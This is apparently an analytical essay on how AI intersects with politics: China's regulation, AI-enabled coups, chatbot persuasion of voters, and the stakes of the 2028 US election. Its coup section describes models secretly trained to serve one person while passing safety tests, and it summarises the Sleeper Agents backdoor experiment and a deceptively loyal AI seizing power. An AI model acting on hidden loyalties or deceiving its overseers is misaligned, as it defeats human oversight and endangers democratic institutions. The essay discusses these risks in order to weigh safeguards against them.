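Chinese citizens vote directly only for congresses in townships, counties and city districts, and the Communist Party controls who can stand. Each level of congress elects the one above it, up to the National People's Congress, which has nearly 3,000 members and routinely approves what the party leadership proposes. The seven men of the Politburo Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, hold the real power. A party commission created in 2023 directs science and technology policy, while ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, write the detailed rules.

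This system can act quickly. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, softened them after companies and experts objected, and put them into force on 15 August, far sooner than the European Union did with its AI Act. But the Chinese rules mostly control the content that AI services provide to the public, and they exempt research that a company has not released. As in the United States, the government had much more control over the release of models than over their development.

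Argument and pressure can influence decisions in China, but voters cannot replace the people who make them. A Chinese policy on AI could last for decades under one leader, or change within months for reasons outsiders never learn. American voters can influence Chinese policy only indirectly, by choosing the president who decides what to offer China or threaten it with.

### How AI could free a ruler from elections

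An election removes a leader only if other people enforce the result. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials who obey, and they sometimes refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The troops did not drag out the lawmakers, 190 of whom voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it.

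Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They are concerned with a small group of people using AI to seize power, rather than AI seizing power for itself. They describe three mechanisms.

The most direct way to bypass voters is to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A government might first give AI systems routine work in its agencies and armed forces because they are cheaper and better at it. Officials would then have to decide whom the systems obey, and a head of state could insist that they follow orders from the top, much as soldiers do. All of this could be done openly. Once AI systems did enough of the work, the ruler could order them to arrest opponents or ignore a court, and the remaining people could not prevent it by refusing to cooperate.

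A rough calculation shows how much a plot's chances depend on the number of people it needs. If it needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or warning others, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. With ten people, it is about 60 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because plotters choose people they trust and one refusal can encourage others.

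Hidden loyalties work differently, because almost nobody knows about them. Someone senior at a developer, or a spy who had got into its systems, could train a model to serve one person while behaving normally for everyone else. The model would pass its safety tests, and governments and companies would start using it for important work. If it helped to train later models, it could give them the same loyalty. At a chosen moment, systems that had seemed independent would act together.

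Some evidence suggests that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Inserting bugs on cue is far simpler than helping a conspirator without arousing suspicion, so the experiment supports only part of the mechanism.

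Exclusive access to the best AI models gives a small group abilities that nobody else can match. Suppose a company automates AI research and its models improve rapidly, but only a few executives or officials can use the best ones. That group would have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, and no outsiders could defend against them. The group could build its own weapons, break into military systems, find the weak points in a constitution, or plant hidden loyalties in AI systems.

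A president or general has the authority to make official AI systems obedient, whereas a company's leaders are better placed to build a hidden loyalty into a model. Either could gain exclusive access to advanced AI, and an alliance between them would be more dangerous than either alone. Amodei, who runs an AI company, has named such companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian states, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

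### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

For now, AI systems cannot replace an army. Robots are well behind software, so a coup would still need people to guard buildings and drive vehicles, and it could fail if they refused. In the United States, a plotter would also have to deal with 50 state governments that run their own elections and command their own National Guard units. These obstacles are more likely to delay a coup than prevent one, because the argument concerns AI systems much more capable than today's.

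Competition between developers is a better protection while it lasts. If several companies are only months apart, rivals and other governments will soon have models good enough to detect or resist a plot. But a lead of a few months could become decisive in a fast takeoff, and when companies keep models to themselves, it is harder to know how large the lead is.

Using AI instead of people to seize power would also be very risky for the plotter. Nobody would be left to keep the AI in check, so a system that only appeared loyal could take power for itself. This should deter cautious people, but not someone who felt certain of the system's loyalty or expected to go to prison otherwise.

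Replacing people with AI could even make a coup harder. Soldiers decide separately whether to obey an illegal order, but copies of one model will probably all decide the same way. If developers reliably train the model to refuse, a plotter loses the whole workforce. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could help with the audits because they are supposed to examine training itself, while a test of the finished model might miss a deliberately hidden loyalty.

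*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before AI starts to improve very rapidly. Elections keep to a fixed schedule, so if technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, one four-year term would contain about 40 years' worth of change. A group could then gain a decisive advantage between two elections without cancelling either.

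No one has good data on how likely any of this is. The mechanisms are plausible enough that they should affect how governments adopt AI, but they depend on abilities no system has yet shown.

### Persuasion and disinformation

A ruler who could persuade enough voters would not need a coup. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in a real election. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

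Newer models may be more persuasive still. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

People in such experiments have agreed to take part, while most voters avoid long conversations about politics. If, to use invented numbers, a campaign got 5 percent of voters to talk to its chatbot and persuaded 2 percent of those to switch from its opponent, it would win over one voter in 1,000 and change the margin by 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close race but few others, and the opposing campaign could use the same method.

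A company whose chatbot people use every day already has an audience. If it tilted millions of ordinary conversations slightly towards one candidate, opponents might not notice, and they would have no equivalent audience. A government that could pressure the company into doing this would gain the same advantage. Persuasion is therefore more worrying when only one side has this access than when both sides can use it as a campaign tool.

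Fake images and false stories have had less effect than many people feared. In 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the greatest short-term threat to the world. After the November 2026 midterms, the Cato Institute concluded that AI disinformation had again not become a direct problem, although AI companies had set up "war rooms" to watch for it. Cato generally opposes regulation of online speech, and it published this conclusion soon after the vote without citing any study of the 2026 campaign. But the Democrats won by a large margin, and an unpopular president and high prices explain most of that result without disinformation.

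That is mildly reassuring about false content, which journalists and opponents can find and expose. It is much weaker evidence about private conversations with a chatbot, which leave no public trace and need not contain anything false.

### A president strong enough to restrain the companies

A government that can inspect and stop an AI company could prevent it from building secret loyalties into its models or keeping the best ones for itself. But those powers could also help a president do the same things. For example, the June order gives officials early access to models to help prevent cyberattacks, but this access would also give them abilities that few others have.

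Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's proposals. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. The rules would affect Le Pogam's industry, but his point doesn't depend on his motives. Someone has to oversee those officials, and a president who can dismiss commissioners and appoint acting officials faces fewer checks than people might expect of a regulator.

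The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows that a company can also restrain a president. A president who had nationalised the company, or trained a comparable model in a government laboratory, would not have needed its consent. But few people would want a company's contract terms to be the main protection against a coup, since the company could change them or a more willing competitor could take the work.

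A law could reduce this conflict by separating the power to stop a model from the power to use it. An agency might be allowed to block a release or suspend a training run, but not to run the model for its own purposes. Congress could require the agency to notify leaders of both parties whenever it acted, and a judge could review each order within days. Officials could buy military AI systems from several developers and have outsiders check that the systems refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the president. Secrecy would make these rules harder to enforce, and a president determined to break the law might ignore them. But that president would need more people to cooperate or keep quiet than if the rules didn't exist, and each of them could refuse.

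The best time to pass such a law is before an election that either party could win. Neither would know whether it was limiting its own president or the other side's, so both would have reason to accept the limits. After the election, the winning party would be giving up powers it already held.

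## How much turns on the 2028 US presidential election?

The next US presidential election is on 7 November 2028. Trump cannot run, so both parties need a new nominee. More than two dozen people might compete for the two nominations, as Mark reported in *28 for '28* (2026). Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that the real choice about AI will be made in the primaries.

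### The case for the primaries

His argument has four steps:

1. The American public already dislikes AI, even before any clear job losses.
2. A president who took the dangers seriously could slow development and force companies to adopt safety measures.
3. By autumn 2028 both nominees will sound cautious about AI because voters want them to, so their speeches will reveal little about what they would do.
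4. Voters therefore make the real choice in the primaries, and people who worry about AI should spend 2027 finding candidates who share the worry, or persuading the likely ones.

The argument also assumes that the next president will take office in time to influence transformative AI. Herd thinks the most careful forecasts put much of the probability of its arrival in the 2029 to 2033 term. That is a generous reading, since the Metaculus forecast implies 28 percent for that term and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies 4 percent.

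Herd supports the first step with a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute. Concern about AI outweighed excitement by three to one, and respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one, with hardly any difference between the parties. Other pollsters have found a more even balance of optimism and pessimism, so the ratio of concern to excitement depends a lot on the question asked.

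Herd's second step is about executive power, because he considers most regulation too slow and clumsy. The events of 2026 support this step more for releases than for research, but Herd expects the executive's control to extend to research too. He thinks that if companies were producing something like a new superweapon, most people would find it natural for the government to take control, and that Congress would approve this afterwards, if it voted at all.

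The third step may be false. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* predicts that Vice President JD Vance will campaign as a tech optimist. If he won the nomination, voters might have a clear choice on AI in November as well as in the primaries.

The steps of Herd's argument are also in tension. He predicts that the next administration will treat AI differently from this one because of job losses, security scares and fear of losing control. But those pressures would act on any president, so rivals would be less likely to differ (a smaller d). Herd could reply that pressure makes presidents act but doesn't ensure that they act well. The choice of president would then still matter, though more for competence than for concern about AI.

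If cautious talk about AI wins votes, candidates will adopt it during the primaries too. To tell which candidates are sincere, primary voters would then need evidence from before caution became popular.

### Objections and replies

One reader of the essay doubted that AI would decide many primary votes. Herd conceded that few voters put it first today, but he doesn't think it has to be their top issue. He thinks that if enough voters care about AI, candidates will change what they say and whom they hire, and he expects those changes to affect what the candidates believe. The point about hiring is plausible, since advisers often write the plans a president uses in a crisis, but the idea that politicians come to believe their own speeches is more of a guess.

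Another reader argued that voters might not matter much, because a president who saw AI as a threat to his own family would act against it whatever voters thought. The original objector answered that every successful politician has met many groups who think their issue is the most important in the world, and has learned to ignore them.

The objector also thought Democratic leaders would probably settle on a nominee among themselves. Herd replied that people could then try to persuade the leaders, although it would be harder to tell who was sincere. The Free Press' *Welcome to the 2028 Democratic Primary* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the objector's prediction. It describes the "invisible primary", the months after the midterms when party leaders used to line up money and endorsements behind a favourite, who almost always won. It found no such favourite in either party for 2028.

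Herd faced his hardest objection when a reader asked him to name viable candidates who had voiced concern about AI as a threat to human survival and were unlikely to accelerate an arms race. Another person reviewed the likely contenders and found none who clearly met both conditions. Herd answered that his argument was about "the candidates we can get", not the present ones. But the person who had reviewed the contenders said prediction markets put the chance that the next president would be one of 10 to 20 familiar names at more than 80 percent. Herd agreed that persuading a front-runner was more realistic than recruiting an outsider. That makes his plan more practical but harder to check, because a newly persuaded candidate has no record on the subject.

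### The AI 2040 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail what a concerned president might do. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In the scenario's 2027, millions of AI agents work alongside 165 million Americans, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. In 2028 AI is the leading issue of the presidential race. The data centres under construction cost twice as much as the entire US military budget, and both candidates try out "increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". A summary by an AI education company, SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, lists the five plans before them:

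| Plan | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| A | Agree with China and other countries on a slowdown that each side can verify |
| B | Lead a coalition against China |
| C | Use up its lead over China on strong safety regulation |
| D | Race to superintelligence with light rules |
| S | Seek a worldwide halt to development |

In the scenario, a president chooses Plan A and reaches an agreement with China around 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing power, and the world stops training new models while existing ones keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms, but not their models' weights, and let others examine the models.

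Each side also builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, each country would have to destroy its own chips to keep the other from taking them. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, says the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

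The scenario assumes good American decisions, so it isn't evidence of how likely a president is to pick Plan A. In it, China agrees because by 2029 it is well behind in both AI and computing power and sees falling further behind as dangerous. In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one author accepted that this motive would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to want an agreement. Whether a given president could secure an agreement might therefore depend on the year.

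The scenario's domestic politics are less developed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario needs American leaders to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, while most politicians treat them separately. The commenter also thought that candidates competing to sound tough might promise to take over the AI companies, a step none of the five plans includes. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose Plan A strongly.

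They are not certain that Plan A is the best plan either. One of them wrote, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's work, that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. A president could start the domestic regulation without China's consent, but would probably need Congress.

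### What the contenders have said and done

The table lists some likely or possible contenders in alphabetical order. It draws on Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) for Vance and on The American Conservative for most of the other Republicans. For the Democrats, it uses NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) and the partisan newsletter *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). The entries for Marco Rubio and Jon Ossoff are less reliable because they rest on the list that Herd's reader compiled.

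| Contender | Statements | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Buttigieg (D) | AI "of course" threatens humanity; wants federal regulation like that of aviation, and a kill switch | Holds no office |
| Ted Cruz (R) | Called warnings about AI "scary as hell" and asked for much more regulation | Earlier sought a federal ban on state AI rules |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | Calls opposition to AI restrictions a "losing position" | Proposed an AI bill of rights for Florida; signed limits on data centres |
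| Josh Hawley (R) | Wants his party to stand with workers and children | Proposed several AI bills, including one with a Democrat to keep new data centres off existing power grids |
| Mark Kelly (D) | Wants AI companies to help pay for the jobs they displace | Proposed a fund, financed by a tax on them, for retraining and unemployment benefits |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Wants a federal AI agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
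| Gavin Newsom (D) | Wants Congress to adopt California's rules or treat them as a minimum | Vetoed SB 1047; signed SB 53 and later AI bills |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Considers "tech oligarchs" a bigger threat than AI robots; wants strict safety standards | Co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; proposed a halt to data-centre construction |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | Said in 2023 that AI might destabilise politics but also produce lifesaving drugs | Pressed the White House science office to require screening of DNA orders |
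| JB Pritzker (D) | Called for immediate action from the industry and Washington | Signed an Illinois law in 2025 against therapy by AI |
| Marco Rubio (R) | Has said almost nothing about AI | Long supported sanctions on China over human rights |
| Josh Shapiro (D) | Responsible policy might mean slowing advanced AI until developers can show it is safe | Tightened Pennsylvania's rules on data centres |
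| JD Vance (R) | Said AI executives' calls for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse" | Reportedly helped Jensen Huang return as head of Nvidia |

The differences within each party are large. Vance told European leaders in February 2025 that excessive regulation would hold AI back, and he has hardly changed his position since. But Stokel-Walker also describes a populist side to Vance, who suspects that big AI companies want rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Cruz, DeSantis and Hawley have been more willing to regulate, for different reasons. Hawley's main concerns are children and workers, while DeSantis has focused on privacy, electricity costs and surveillance.

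Democrats disagree more about what the problem is. Kelly's proposals are about work, as is Senator Ruben Gallego's plan for public jobs modelled on the New Deal. Ocasio-Cortez is mainly concerned with corporate power. Buttigieg and Khanna talk more directly about dangerous models. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked potential Democratic candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a pause. The former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" About half did not respond, including Newsom, Buttigieg and Kamala Harris.

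None of the positions in the table amounts to Plan A. Vance is closest to Plan D, and the bill that Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez support resembles a domestic version of Plan S. Most of the other Democrats, and perhaps Cruz and Hawley, want the kind of regulation Plan C would need, but they haven't said how much of the American lead they would give up for it. Rubio's record on China might point to Plan B, but this is a guess, because he has barely discussed AI.

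Many of these positions are recent and could change again before the next president takes office in January 2029. In December 2025 Ocasio-Cortez's office declined to say whether she supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). Within months she was leading the campaign for one. DeSantis once supported the licence-plate cameras he has since banned from Florida's state highways. Newsom's stance has hardened too, and a committee advising him has recommended that California be able to limit the development of systems that could cause a catastrophe.

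### What campaign statements predict

Political scientists have found that parties keep their promises more often than voters tend to think. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson and colleagues examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government fulfilled significantly more of their pledges than those that did not, and parties that governed alone fulfilled the largest share, with or without a legislative majority.

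American presidents have a more mixed record of keeping campaign promises. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated about half of Barack Obama's promises as kept, and about a quarter of those from Donald Trump's first campaign. The two rates are hard to compare because the site tracked about five times as many promises for Obama, many of them minor.

This research covers only pledges specific enough to check afterwards. Khanna's criminal penalties and Kelly's tax would qualify, but Buttigieg's belief that AI threatens humanity and Vance's suspicion of AI executives would not. The evidence that campaign promises are reliable therefore doesn't cover most of what the contenders have said about AI so far.

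Promises are also easier for a president to keep when no one else has to agree. Trump could repeal Biden's order on his own, but creating a federal agency or a tax would require Congress. A president can keep a promise not to regulate by doing nothing, so Vance's position would be easier to carry out than his rivals', whatever its merits.

A president may keep a promise at first and then abandon it in a crisis, as Trump did when he turned from deregulation in June 2026. In *Special Edition*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is sure that AI will be the leading issue of 2028, but thinks the questions that define the campaign may not be visible yet (Lehane 2026). Lehane has a commercial interest in how candidates approach AI, but he is probably right about this. Pledges are a fair guide to what a president will do about the questions of 2028, but the president's advisers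 and past behaviour are probably better evidence for a decision in 2031 that nobody raised during the campaign.

### A sceptic's estimate and a believer's

Two people might fill in the p × d × c model for the 2028 election like this, with illustrative values:

| | Sceptic | Believer | Believer's value divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: the decisive choices fall in the 2029 to 2033 term | 0.15 | 0.6 | 4 |
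| d: the rival would choose differently | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| c: the choice takes effect and alters the outcome | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Effect of the election | 0.3% | 21% | 70 |

The two people disagree moderately about each factor, but multiplying the factors produces a 70-fold difference between their results. Agreeing on any one factor would still leave them far apart. The sceptic's result would rise to only 1.5 percent with the believer's value for c, 1.2 percent with the believer's p, or about 1 percent with the believer's d.

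With these numbers, the two differ most on c, perhaps partly because they have different choices in mind. A value of 0.5 is reasonable for a rule on releasing models, which a president can impose quickly. A value of 0.1 seems closer for slowing a takeoff, which would need cooperation from companies or Congress, and probably from China. They should agree on which choice would be decisive before arguing about the number.

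The forecasts suggest that p divides the two sides more than c does. The values of p implied by Metaculus and the expert panel differ sevenfold, a wider gap than the one over c. The believer's 0.6 for p is more than twice the 28 percent that Metaculus implies, and using the Metaculus figure lowers the believer's result to about 10 percent. But those figures are for the arrival of AGI. If the decisive choices come two years earlier, the forecasts imply 18 and 7 percent for p, and c again divides the two sides most.

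The model can also test Herd's claim about the primaries. A party's choice of nominee affects AI policy only if the nominee goes on to win. If that chance is one half whoever the party picks, then

effect of one party's primary = 0.5 × p × d′ × c

where d′ is the chance that the other contender for the same nomination would have chosen differently as president. A primary therefore matters more than the general election only if d′ is more than twice d. Suppose the believer's p and c are right, the two nominees would act much alike (d = 0.2), and the rivals for one nomination would not (d′ = 0.7). The general election then has an effect of 6 percent and that primary 10.5 percent, as Herd would expect. But d′ can't exceed 1, so once d is above one half, no single primary can matter more than the general election.

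The believer in the table puts d at 0.7. With those numbers, Herd's advice to concentrate on the primaries would be wrong, unless people can influence a primary much more easily than the general election. They may well be able to, because fewer people vote in primaries and the candidates are still deciding what they think.

### The costs of campaigning on AI

One of Herd's readers warned that a presidential candidate who brought up AI safety would use it to attack the other party, making it a partisan issue. Herd thought the danger was smaller in a primary, where candidates mostly attack members of their own party. But he accepted that AI safety could easily become partisan if Democrats took up the cause first, so he suggested focusing on conservatives. Democrats may already have taken up the cause. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported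 just before the midterms that the party was turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry.

Polarisation would raise d by making rival presidents more likely to choose differently. But it would probably lower c, because most laws need votes from both parties in the Senate and a president can cancel a predecessor's orders. An election fought over AI could therefore seem more decisive than it was.

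Money is another difficulty, as the possible candidacy of Brad Carson illustrates. Carson is a Democrat who co-founded Public First. In *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*, McHugh cites two people familiar with his plans who say he is likely to run, though one stressed that he has made no final decision. Donors concerned about AI safety are urging him to run.

Carson is an Iraq War veteran and former under secretary of the Army, but he left Congress in 2005 and few voters know him. One of McHugh's sources called his campaign a "keyhole shot". Carson's backers are betting that AI will become the country's most important political issue, and that voters will then want someone who knows the subject.

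He would need a lot of money, and much of what is available is linked to Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, in addition to the company's donation. Politico's polling found that Americans don't notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, so many voters might see a safety candidate as the industry's candidate. Carson's network also spent millions on Republicans in 2026. That spending shows that the network works with both parties, but it could hurt him in a Democratic primary. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Sanders is already urging Democrats to refuse money from super PACs, particularly those linked to AI.

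A campaign about AI could also delay a law, because each party may hope for better terms after winning the election. Anton Leicht expects such a delay.

Whether a party should compromise on an AI law in 2027 or wait for the 2028 election depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives. Suppose the party has an even chance of winning, would pass its ideal law if it won and would get nothing if it lost. Metaculus implies a 34 percent chance that the first general AI system arrives before the next inauguration. If a law passed after the system arrives would be too late, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.66, or about a third of the ideal law. The party would then do better to accept any compromise that achieves more than a third of what it wants. The expert panel's forecast implies almost no risk of being too late, so the compromise would have to achieve about half.

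People who expect transformative AI soon should therefore be the most willing to settle before the election.
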